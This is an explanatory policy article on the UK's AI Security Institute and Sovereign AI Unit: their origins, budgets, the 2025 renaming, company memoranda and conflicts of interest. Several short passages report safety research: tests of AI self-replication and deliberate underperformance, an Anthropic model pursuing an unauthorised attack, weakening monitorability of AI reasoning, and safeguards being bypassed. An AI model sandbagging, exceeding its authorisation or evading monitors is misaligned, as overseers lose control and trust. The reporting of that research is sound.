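# The UK's Sovereign AI Unit and AI Security Institute: Growth and Security in British AI Policy

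## What the two bodies do and where they came from

The British government runs two bodies for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable AI models and studies how they might cause serious harm. The Sovereign AI Unit backs British AI companies with public money, time on state-funded supercomputers and help with visas. Both belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the government abolished the department and created the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

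The British government both invests in AI companies and assesses the dangers of AI, and each job may interfere with the other. Ministers who want AI companies to grow in Britain have a reason not to welcome bad news about them, and any money or computing time given to one body is unavailable to the other. On the other hand, a country with no stake in the AI industry may have little say over how safe its products are. For much of 2023 one small team did both jobs, and the way the government split them explains a good deal about the two bodies it has now.

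### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute says its mission is to equip governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by ...". It has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it also makes grants to outside researchers. It mainly studies frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Its founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), also included narrower systems that could do a lot of damage.

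In a recent study, the institute compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly the time a government has to prepare after a dangerous skill appears in a closed model and before it appears in an open one, which nobody can recall once it is released.

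The institute also tests models before companies release them. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, represented the prime minister at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A week later he described the testing method to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Testers need the model in the form the public will get. If the company plans to sell a chatbot, they can test it through the chat window. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers have to try that too, and if the release will be open-source, they need to test the full model. Under the early agreements, companies also promised not to use the testers' inputs in later versions, so that questions about weapons, for example, could not help train the next model.

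The institute's test results have limited effect because it is not a regulator. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute would not designate any system as safe or hold responsibility for release decisions. The institute also depends on companies' goodwill. Nine companies agreed at Bletchley to testing before release, but when the MP Dawn Butler pressed Clifford on the strength of that agreement, he answered that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he thought they had signed in good faith. The alternative would be statutory powers, granted by an Act of Parliament, such as a power to compel a company to submit a model for testing.

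### The Sovereign AI Unit

DSIT set up the Sovereign AI Unit in 2025. Since April 2026 the unit has run a £500 million investment fund under the name Sovereign AI. The idea behind it is "sovereign capability", which means AI companies, computing power, data and skills that a country controls or can rely on without another country's consent. The unit describes its purpose in a job advertisement, *Managing Partner*, as using Britain's AI capabilities for economic growth and national security.

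James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, chairs the Sovereign AI Unit. According to ITPro's *UK government targets 'sovereign AI' gains*, he remains a partner there while in the role, and some of the unit's staff come from the AI Security Institute.

Sovereign AI offers start-ups up to £10 million in return for shares, on market terms. Separately, it offers awards and contracts of up to £10 million. It can also speed up visas for people the start-ups want to hire and open up national datasets. Each company can get up to a million hours on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train AI models. This is about as much computing as 114 GPUs would provide running continuously for a year.

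The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* identifies the machine providing those hours as Isambard-AI, part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the publicly funded pool of British AI supercomputers. In 2023 DSIT promised the safety institute priority access to AIRR. Both bodies therefore have a claim on the same machines, and someone in government has to decide which gets access first.

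They also deal with some of the same companies. The OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026) lists memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI among the unit's activities. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation and usually has no legal force. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the first companies to promise the government's safety researchers access to their models. The government is therefore seeking partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI while testing their models for dangers. That need not compromise the testing, and AISI has its own memorandum with Google DeepMind. But companies give the testers access voluntarily, so a dispute with one could harm both the partnership and the testing.

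### One taskforce with both jobs

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million. Foundation models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge amounts of data and can be used for many different tasks. The press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, gives the purpose as "sovereign capabilities and broad adoption of safe and reliable foundation models". The taskforce was to spend the money on infrastructure and public service procurement, with pilots in public services within six months. It was also to make Britain a "standard bearer" for AI safety. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of such systems.

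The emphasis soon moved to safety. In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur and a founder of the venture capital fund Plural, as chair. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, made safety research the priority for the coming months because Sunak was about to host a global summit on the subject. Hogarth found one frontier AI researcher in DSIT, with three years' experience. By 7 September he had hired a team with more than 50 years' combined experience, and the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described its mission as building a research team that could evaluate risk at the frontier of AI, and did not mention building up British AI companies.

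Yet on 19 September ministers were still describing the taskforce's older, wider remit to Parliament. The UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) said its teams would develop safety research, "strengthen UK AI capability" and find uses for frontier models in the public sector. Some capability work did go on, and by late October the taskforce had helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, according to Hogarth (2023).

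The split came in November 2023, when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (the government changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025). DSIT gave the institute responsibility for evaluations, safety research and sharing information with other governments, companies and the public. Its mission was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. DSIT kept the rest of the taskforce's remit, strengthening British AI capability and finding public sector uses for AI, as "policy functions". DSIT did not explain the division, but it wrote that government should provide evaluations independent of commercial pressures, which is hard to reconcile with having the testing team also promote the industry. The institute nevertheless remained part of DSIT, which was still responsible for supporting the industry.

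In April the government described the taskforce's £100 million as funding for infrastructure and procurement. By November DSIT was citing "the initial £100 million investment" in the taskforce as evidence that Britain spent more on AI safety than any other country. Neither document breaks the sum down, so it is unclear how far the money was redirected to safety research and how far it was only relabelled.

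The founding paper also defined AI safety broadly, as understanding, preventing and mitigating any harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. In British usage, "security" has since come to stress crime and threats to the state, while "safety" still covers all serious harm, including humans losing control of AI.

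At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023, an MP asked Donelan whether public spending on supercomputers was a step towards a sovereign language model. She said no. The priority was to get AI into public services, and she pointed to a new incubator that the Cabinet Office had set up with Downing Street. The public services work therefore had a team elsewhere in government, and the computing work continued through the AIRR, but the government had no institution dedicated to building up British AI companies until 2025.

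At the same hearing, MPs asked about Hogarth's investments. Sarah Munby, the department's top civil servant, said she had gone through every line of his portfolio with him. He had agreed to sell his holdings in companies within the taskforce's scope, at their value on the day of his appointment, and he took no pay. Rebecca Long Bailey, a Labour MP, asked whether the public had to take the department's word for this. Munby replied that this was usually how the process worked. Hogarth's terms were stricter than those that let Wise remain a partner at Balderton, but the jobs differ. A fund benefits from having a chair with close ties to the market, while such ties are a greater risk for a testing body.

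### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

After Labour won the 2024 election, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Clifford to write a plan for AI. Clifford had advised on the taskforce's creation and served as vice-chair of its advisory board. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) came out on 13 January 2025 with 50 recommendations. The last was to create "UK Sovereign AI", a unit with a mandate to maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI".

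If AI kept progressing at the same pace, Clifford wrote, by 2029 it would be a dominant factor in economic performance and national security, and whoever decided how the systems work, "including their approach to safety", would have enormous influence over everyone else. He argued that Britain should therefore be an "AI maker, not an AI taker", with national champions. He expected that private investors would not fund a new challenger to the leading companies on their own for at least two or three years, so the state should act more like Japan's trade ministry or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s. He wanted the unit to invest directly, form joint ventures, find sites and power for data centres, share valuable public data, recruit founders from abroad and introduce companies to the intelligence agencies. In exchange, the unit was to secure a share of the profits and influence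 over how frontier AI is governed.

The weakest part of the argument is the step from investment to influence. A shareholding in a start-up gives the government some say over that start-up, but none over OpenAI or Google unless the start-up becomes big enough to matter to them. Otherwise, the unit would have to make deals with the leading companies directly, which Clifford also suggested. He recommended that the government "continue to support and grow" the safety institute, which he called the first of its kind to test frontier models before release and a source of international influence for Britain. He also wanted more money for its grants, and said that any regulation of frontier models should prioritise preserving the trust the institute had built with companies. He proposed a government headhunting team that could recruit for both bodies, but did not discuss what should happen when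 their interests conflict.

The government accepted both recommendations the same day, in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025). It promised a new "function" to support national champions. The tools it listed included data centre zones, datasets, help for people relocating to Britain and contacts with the security services, but not direct investment, which Clifford had listed first. It went further than Clifford on the safety institute, announcing that it intended to establish it in law as a statutory body. The legislation would determine whether the institute could compel companies to hand over models.

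### What the 2025 Spending Review gave each body

HM Treasury's *Spending Review June 2025* (2025) set aside £2 billion for AI over the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. The money was to pay for the Sovereign AI Unit and at least a twentyfold expansion of the AIRR, among other things. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* coverage gives the amount for each body within that total.

| | Four years, 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Average per year |
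|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | £240 million | £60 million |
| Sovereign AI Unit | up to £500 million | up to £125 million |
| All AI funding in the review | £2 billion | £500 million |

The unit thus got up to about twice as much as the institute. This ratio is less informative than it seems, because the institute can't recover what it spends on salaries and tests, while some of the unit's money buys shares that the government may one day sell. Also, £60 million a year pays for a lot of research.

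DSIT (2025) published yearly research budgets that October, which gave AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That is a 9% cut followed by a freeze, and inflation will reduce the value of the frozen budget. The department's total research budget, meanwhile, was growing faster than prices. AISI's allocation is roughly in line with the promise of 2023. Emran Mian, a senior DSIT official, had told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute had £100 million over two years and that this level, about £50 million a year, would continue to the end of the decade. But in January ministers had agreed to the growth that Clifford had asked for. In a footnote to the October figures, DSIT described the institute's allocation as enough "to maintain current operations".

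## February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

A month after the government accepted Clifford's plan, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders, and explained it again to Parliament ten days later. His two explanations differed slightly, which made it hard to tell whether he had changed the institute's work or only its name.

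### What Kyle added and what he ruled out

In that day's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that AI makes easier, including making child sexual abuse images. The institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the laboratory would help assess "dual-use" scientific capabilities, meaning skills that serve both ordinary research and weapons development. He also told the institute to test models from every country, open or closed, and said it would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly.

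The press release also states that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", the line that caused most of the controversy. A few paragraphs later, Kyle promises that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before, and Kyle told his Munich audience that its scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, Kyle (2025) used softer wording, saying that the work "doesn't centre on" these subjects and that the new name reflected the team's long-standing priorities. But in a letter that day to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) again wrote "will not focus on". Strictly read, neither phrase prohibits the institute from studying bias.

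The letter to Onwurah says that DSIT would address bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies, and a programme on AI assurance, which is intended to make sure that the economy adopts AI responsibly. Neither commits anyone to testing frontier models for bias.

The press release did not mention humans losing control of AI, but Kyle spent a good part of his speech on it. He called such a loss "catastrophic" and said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025), a Fortune article first published before Kyle spoke, reported that the institute no longer seemed to be looking at "AI running amok". That was wrong, but Meyer had little reason to think otherwise from the press release.

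Kyle said in a video report by Brooksl that he made the change because he wanted "to be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", which he had watched for six or seven months. In Munich he supported this by citing the institute's results. In 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and testers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they examined.

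### The agreement with Anthropic

In the same press release, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and credited it to "the UK's new Sovereign AI unit". The agreement itself, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), does not mention the unit. The parties are Anthropic and DSIT, the unit's parent department. Kyle signed it on 13 February with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

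Most of the memorandum concerns the economy and public services. The two sides planned to explore how AI could help people find government information online, and hoped to cooperate on scientific research, supply chains and support for start-ups. Anthropic would also share data on how people use Claude at work. Under the only clause that mentions AISI, DSIT and Anthropic continue their existing research through the institute on the abilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum is not legally binding, mentions no money and leaves later purchasing decisions open.

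DSIT was therefore courting a company whose models it also tested. The Stack's *UK gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* pointed out that the institute had done pre-release testing of Claude only a few months earlier. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, wrote that safety evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She was writing about military uses of AI, but her argument applies here. Officials who want to put Claude on a government website have reason to hope that testers find nothing alarming. Outsiders would probably never know if that hope, or the testers' reliance on Anthropic for access, led testers to soften a finding.

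DSIT has since chosen Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with help for people looking for work. Anthropic described this as building on the memorandum. DSIT signed similar documents with OpenAI in July 2025 and with Google DeepMind that December. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) covers security as well as opportunities.

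Ministers have not answered the objection directly. Kyle said in Munich that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". A tester that cannot block a product has less power for a company to corrupt, but its influence depends almost entirely on how frankly it reports its findings. A year later an MP asked whether the government had agreed measurable deliverables with the three companies. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his reply as a DSIT minister, Narayan (2026) listed none. He pointed to the GOV.UK assistant and said that OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed dozens of weaknesses before releasing their models, thanks to their work with AISI. This is evidence that cooperation makes models safer, but it does not show what happens when a company disagrees with a finding.

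AISI also has close ties to the companies that don't involve the Sovereign AI Unit. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to inform governments and help the companies strengthen their systems, so AISI partly advises the firms it examines.

Still, AISI has published work that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic. Its evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview found a significant improvement at simulated cyber-attacks. In October 2026 it added an investigation into why another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, pursued an unauthorised attack. AISI would probably not have published that investigation if it were shielding Anthropic, though outsiders can't tell what it has withheld.

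Concern about Anthropic's ties to British public bodies continued in September 2026, when Onwurah wrote to Narayan about Matt Clifford, who had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called this "a clear conflict of interest". Her complaint was about ARIA, not AISI, but she also asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

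### Paris, Washington and the choice of words

Three days before Kyle spoke in Munich, the US vice president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He also said American AI must stay free of ideological bias and complained about governments policing "so-called misinformation".

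Britain and the United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration, which 60 countries signed. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government said it agreed with much of the text but thought it lacked practical clarity about global governance and didn't address national security enough. Britain did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the summit. Downing Street said, "This isn't about the US". In a July letter to another peer, the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons for not signing.

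The denial concerned the declaration rather than the institute's name. The link between the name and Washington is an inference by commentators. Axios, which reported the new name before Kyle announced it, mentioned it alongside the Trump administration's move away from safety as a main goal. Meyer went further and wrote that the revised mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Neither offered evidence that anyone in Washington had asked for the change.

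The inference still has some support, though I think the evidence is only suggestive. Bias and free speech had been at most a small part of the institute's published work, so Kyle had little practical need to disown them. Vance had complained about both that same week, and the disclaimer makes more sense if Kyle expected him to hear it. But Kyle also talked at length about losing control of AI, which he would not have done if he had simply wanted to please Vance.

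Cooperation with Washington continued. The United States also dropped "safety" from the name of its institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a later technology agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments promised to advance the partnership between their institutes.

### A sharper focus or a retreat

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". Ayesha Bhatti made a similar point as a criticism in the Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), arguing that the new name "achieves little" because the institute had always worked mainly on extreme risks. She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI.

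Others saw a retreat from work on social harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told reporters he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. If he is right, neglecting bias would also hurt growth. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

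Khlaaf, by contrast, saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier AI. She argued that these models are vulnerable to cyber-attack and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from them, so a superficial check "under the banner of security" could clear them for use too early. Her reading goes beyond Kyle's announcement, which covered research into dangerous scientific capabilities but not the approval of military systems.

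### What the institute has worked on since

Social questions were part of the institute's work before 2025. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute named misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems as the main areas of risk. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, would lead the work on societal impacts. That year the institute also published two case studies of its testing, one on misuse and one on bias, according to We Count's *AI Safety Institute Approach to Evaluations*.

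Three months after the renaming, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience, which was new that year. By July a team was studying people's emotional dependence on chatbots, overreliance on AI in critical services, fraud, and instability in financial markets. In *Navigating the uncharted*, the institute also expressed interest in AI's effects on jobs, education and the justice system. Meyer's report that the institute had stopped watching societal risks was therefore wrong, or at least soon out of date.

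AISI also published more research on influence after the renaming. Its list of publications has one earlier post under that heading, on whether people want AI to seem human, and four later ones, on political information for voters, persuasion, flattery by chatbots, and whether AI systems admit to being AI. The persuasion study, based on large-scale experiments with conversational AI, appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

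The institute also continued its safety research on loss of control under the new name. The 2025 agenda describes 50 tasks for testing whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, and plans for detecting models that deliberately underperform in tests. In December 2026 the institute returned to the subject in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. Companies often use one AI system to monitor the actions and written reasoning of another, so that they can stop it before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

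The work on crime expanded slowly. In its early tests, AISI collected requests for criminal help, such as how to embezzle money without auditors noticing, reworded them many times and put them to various models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, insubstantial help or substantial help. The tests used only text and single requests, and they measured whether a model complied, not whether its help would make a crime easier. In July 2025, five months after Kyle launched the team, AISI was still advertising for staff in *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* Work on child abuse images and on fraud followed over the next year. AISI also carried out Kyle's instruction to test models from everywhere, and in July 2026 it published an assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, jointly with its American counterpart.

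Bias is the only topic that seems to have disappeared. It is not among the six areas in the agenda, and no title in AISI's list of publications mentions it, before or after the renaming. The institute therefore gave up little existing work, though it had promised much more. Its criteria do not clearly exclude bias, since they include "severe and widespread harm" as well as threats to national security. They also favour risks that the most advanced models make worse, and bias occurs in much simpler software, which is a fair argument for leaving it to another body. However, Kyle's letter did not assign the testing of frontier models for bias to any other body.

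Khlaaf's concern is harder to check because AISI left its work on dual-use science out of the published agenda and said that it could not disclose all its methods and aims. The public record therefore contains very little about what the partnership with the defence laboratory has produced.

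## The Sovereign AI fund since April 2026: help or competition for safety work

On 15 April 2026, the day before the Sovereign AI fund opened, Narayan (2026) wrote to Chi Onwurah about technology sovereignty. He said the fund would invest in young AI companies and so give them "a stake in Britain". He also said that the government needed to assess security risks for itself, and that AISI gave it that ability. He presented the two bodies as parts of one national capability and did not discuss whether they might hinder each other.

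### How the fund works

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, launched the fund at the headquarters of Wayve, a British self-driving car company. The £500 million fund invests in companies at every stage from their first outside funding to rapid growth. Its chair, James Wise, had written in February that the unit was "not a grant-making institution" and would invest commercially so that taxpayers would share in the profits, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government’s £500m sovereign AI fund bids to commercialise research* (2026). But the fund's website now lists grants among its offers.

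Sovereign AI's home page lists a range of £1 million to £10 million for a single investment, but the page's description for search engines lists £1 million to £20 million. The fund can spend about £125 million a year on average, roughly 2% of the £6 billion in venture capital that British AI start-ups raised in 2025. Its appeal to founders therefore depends a good deal on what else the state can offer.

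Apart from computing time, the fund mainly offers help with hiring and sales. Companies that receive investment get visa decisions within a working day and an initial ten free visas for research staff, according to the University of Bristol. The fund also helps them compete for government contracts. Narayan told Onwurah that the government would be an early customer for some of the start-ups, because early revenue helps them attract private investors.

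The fund has five priority sectors: computing infrastructure, foundation models, health and life sciences, scientific discovery, and "Trust, Safety & Assurance". The last covers ways of testing and monitoring AI systems in fields such as healthcare, finance and defence. The fund argues that Britain does not need to build every model, because it can "define the conditions under which models are trusted". It mentions AISI as one of the country's advantages in this sector. A start-up with good testing tools could help AISI and also serve the many businesses whose AI systems AISI will never examine.

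### What it has backed so far

The fund's first equity investment was in Callosum, and on the same day it gave six other companies computing time. It has since invested in two AI chip designers, OLIX and Fractile.

| Company | Product | Support | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callosum | Systems that help advanced AI run smoothly | Shares | April 2026 |
| Prima Mente | AI for biology and medicine | Computing time | April 2026 |
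| Doubleword | Software for running AI tasks more cheaply | Computing time | April 2026 |
| Cosine | AI coding assistant | Computing time | April 2026 |
| Cursive | AI for real-time online content | Computing time | April 2026 |
| Odyssey | AI that learns how the world works | Computing time | April 2026 |
| Twig | Automated laboratories that design microbes | Computing time | April 2026 |
| OLIX | Chips for running AI models | Shares | July 2026 |
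| Fractile | Chips for running AI models | Shares | November 2026 |

Going by these descriptions, none of the nine is mainly a safety or security company. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026) lists OLIX as the fifth company in which the fund bought shares. The fund therefore made three other purchases between Callosum and OLIX, and one of those companies could belong to the fifth sector.

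AISI's knowledge would still be useful to several of the nine. Twig uses automated laboratories to design and test new microbes quickly, and AISI studies how AI might help people misuse biology. Nothing suggests that Twig's work is dangerous, but a company like this would benefit from AISI's advice. The fund also offers its companies "independent product validation", though Bristol's announcement does not say who provides it. AISI would be well qualified to validate AI models, but it would then be helping to sell products that it might later have to criticise.

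The Cabinet Office says all the supported companies have a meaningful presence in Britain, which means that their founders, leadership, headquarters or much of their staff must be there. Its press release mentions no safety requirement. This may be a missed opportunity, because the fund could require in its contracts that any company training a powerful model with its money or computing time let AISI test the model before release, which AISI has no legal power to demand. The contracts may contain terms that the press release leaves out.

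### Computing time and staff

Isambard-AI had 5,448 GPUs when it opened fully in July 2025. Running without a break for a year, they would provide about 47.7 million GPU hours (5,448 × 8,760). Each company can receive up to a million hours, about 2% of that total. The six companies that received computing time in April could use up to 13% between them. By August the fund was supporting eleven companies, which would use 23% if they all received the maximum and used it within a year.

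The real figure is probably lower, because some companies will get less than the maximum or spread it over several years, and the fund also offers time on Dawn, a supercomputer in Cambridge. Still, 13% of Isambard-AI is enough for other users to notice. The effect on AISI depends on how the government divides AIRR time between the institute, academic researchers and the fund's companies. Neither the fund's terms nor Bristol's announcement gives the division or mentions the priority access that DSIT promised the institute in 2023.

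A shortage would most affect AISI's work running open-weight models and doing experiments in which it trains or alters a model, because this work needs GPUs. AISI can test closed models such as Claude without much computing power of its own. The planned expansion of the AIRR should make room for everyone by 2030, but demand will grow too. The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the prime minister and cabinet, wants ministers to set aside supercomputer time for trials of British models in public services, according to *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* (Koopman, 2026).

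There is little evidence about staff moving from AISI to the fund. IT Pro reported that some would, but gave no names or numbers. Losing two or three people would hardly matter to AISI unless they led a team. Some moves might even be useful, since a fund that wants to invest in safety companies needs people who can tell a good test from a bad one.

The start-ups the fund backs may be more serious rivals for AISI's staff than the fund itself. The fund's description of the foundation models sector says it wants to back founders from "frontier labs", the same companies from which AISI recruits its senior researchers. Helping these people start businesses in Britain gives them an alternative to working for the government, probably a better paid one. But the fund's visas also bring more of them into the country, and some may later want to join AISI. It is unclear which effect is larger.

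### When the state owns part of a company it may test

In June 2026 Cosine announced a plan to build Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier AI model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* that eleven companies had signed memoranda of understanding to help shape it, including BT, HSBC, NatWest and the arms manufacturer BAE Systems. Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI. Even the fund's maximum allocation of computing power is tiny by leading American companies' standards, so Cosine will need much more of it or very efficient methods to reach the frontier.

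Suppose that Cosine succeeds and AISI finds that Lumen Sovereign gives dangerous help with cyber-attacks. The government has supplied the computing time and may want to buy the product, and banks and defence companies have publicly supported it. Any official who reads a draft of AISI's report will know how embarrassing it could be. AISI's main means of pressure is publishing its findings, or threatening to, and a government with a stake in the company would be tempted to interfere with that.

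The stake in Cosine may not include shares. In August the Cabinet Office counted eleven supported companies, including five in which the fund had bought shares. Those five and the six that received computing time in April, including Cosine, add up to eleven, which suggests that Cosine was not among the five. The fund could still invest in it later.

Where the fund owns shares, the financial conflict is small. The November funding round valued Fractile at more than £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the fund kept to its advertised limit of £10 million, it owns at most 0.2% of the company, or at most 0.4% under the higher limit of £20 million. No minister would suppress a safety report to protect a stake that small. Besides, Fractile and OLIX make chips, which AISI doesn't test.

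The political conflict is larger because ministers have publicly tied themselves to these companies. Kendall said at the launch that the government was "betting on Britain", and Narayan said that Fractile represented the best of British ambition. Computer Weekly reported that the fund would help its companies deal with regulation and shape it. That is reasonable for a start-up that finds the rules confusing. But if Britain regulates frontier models, the fund's companies will have had state help in influencing the rules, and they may well argue against compulsory testing.

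Governments have handled such conflicts before. The Treasury owned shares in NatWest until 2025, while the Financial Conduct Authority, a regulator with its own legal powers, supervised the bank. AISI has no such powers. The fund could partly compensate by disclosing which of its companies AISI has tested, and AISI could commit in advance to publishing its results on them. In her September letter about Matt Clifford's role at Anthropic, Onwurah asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having a person step aside from particular decisions. The question also applies to the fund, because the government can't step aside from decisions about companies it both invests in and tests.

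### Does a stronger AI industry give AISI more influence?

Ministers would reply that AISI depends on foreign companies, and therefore on foreign governments, so anything that makes Britain harder to ignore also protects AISI. *Locked in*, a November 2026 report from the London think tank IPPR, offers some evidence for this. It states that the United States has previously asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI. If so, a company's goodwill does not guarantee access, because the US government can overrule it.

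In a speech quoted in the UK government's *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, the technology secretary said Britain should reduce its "over dependencies" without trying to build everything alone, and become indispensable in some important technologies. Narayan made the same case when the fund invested in OLIX, saying, "Countries that build chips will build leverage." The idea is that if American AI companies relied on a British chip, the United States would be more reluctant to cut Britain off from their models.

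For this to work, one of the fund's companies would have to become very important because of the fund. Fractile is the most promising candidate, but its £500 million round also included CapitalG, the growth fund of Google's parent company, and the American firms Lightspeed and Redpoint, so it could probably have raised the money without the fund. A 0.2% holding also would not let the government decide whom Fractile sells to. That power would come from export and takeover laws, which apply whether or not the government owns shares. At most, the fund makes such companies more likely to start in Britain and stay there.

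AISI's record also counts against the argument. The leading companies agreed to give AISI access before Britain had a sovereign AI fund, and they have kept working with it because its researchers find weaknesses that the companies want to fix. The fund is also very small for the job. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* reports that more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity is in the United States and China, and concludes that most countries will never be able to sustain frontier AI infrastructure on their own.

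The case for British computing power is stronger than the case for British shareholdings. With its own machines, AISI can study open-weight models without permission from any company or foreign government. Those models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so AISI could still learn a good deal about the frontier if the United States stopped all access, though it could no longer warn anyone before release. But this benefit comes from the AIRR, and the fund's companies are extra users of it.

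A British frontier model would help in a similar way, because AISI could examine it in full and try out new methods on it. Much of what AISI learned would apply to other models, though it still couldn't tell how well Anthropic or OpenAI had secured theirs.

The fund could help with standards and security tools, but so far it mostly has not. It has a sector for start-ups that sell tests of AI systems, and a start-up whose tests were widely used could influence how companies around the world check their systems. The nine companies in the table mostly make chips, cheaper computing and applications. The most direct national security benefit that the Cabinet Office claims for Fractile is less dependence on "fragile overseas supply chains".

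AISI can also count as a sovereign capability. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, published by the technology industry's trade association, techUK, argues that a country which can't find the failures of a military AI system itself has to rely on the seller, which "is not sovereignty". The same holds for civilian systems. In *Prepare or decline*, Kendall (2026) listed AISI among the strengths that let Britain shape AI, along with its universities, talent and technology companies. If she and techUK are right, a minister who wants sovereignty has a reason to spend more on AISI as well as on start-ups. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an extra £120 million for AISI and £60 million for the fund.

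### The sovereignty proposals of autumn 2026

By then, several groups were asking for much more than the fund. The Council for Science and Technology sent Narayan its advice in July and published it on 19 October. It warned that without urgent action Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little say over the technology. Koopman reported that the council wanted the government to map the country's AI infrastructure and appoint one official to coordinate investment decisions. The council also recommended testing British models in public services, including healthcare and national security.

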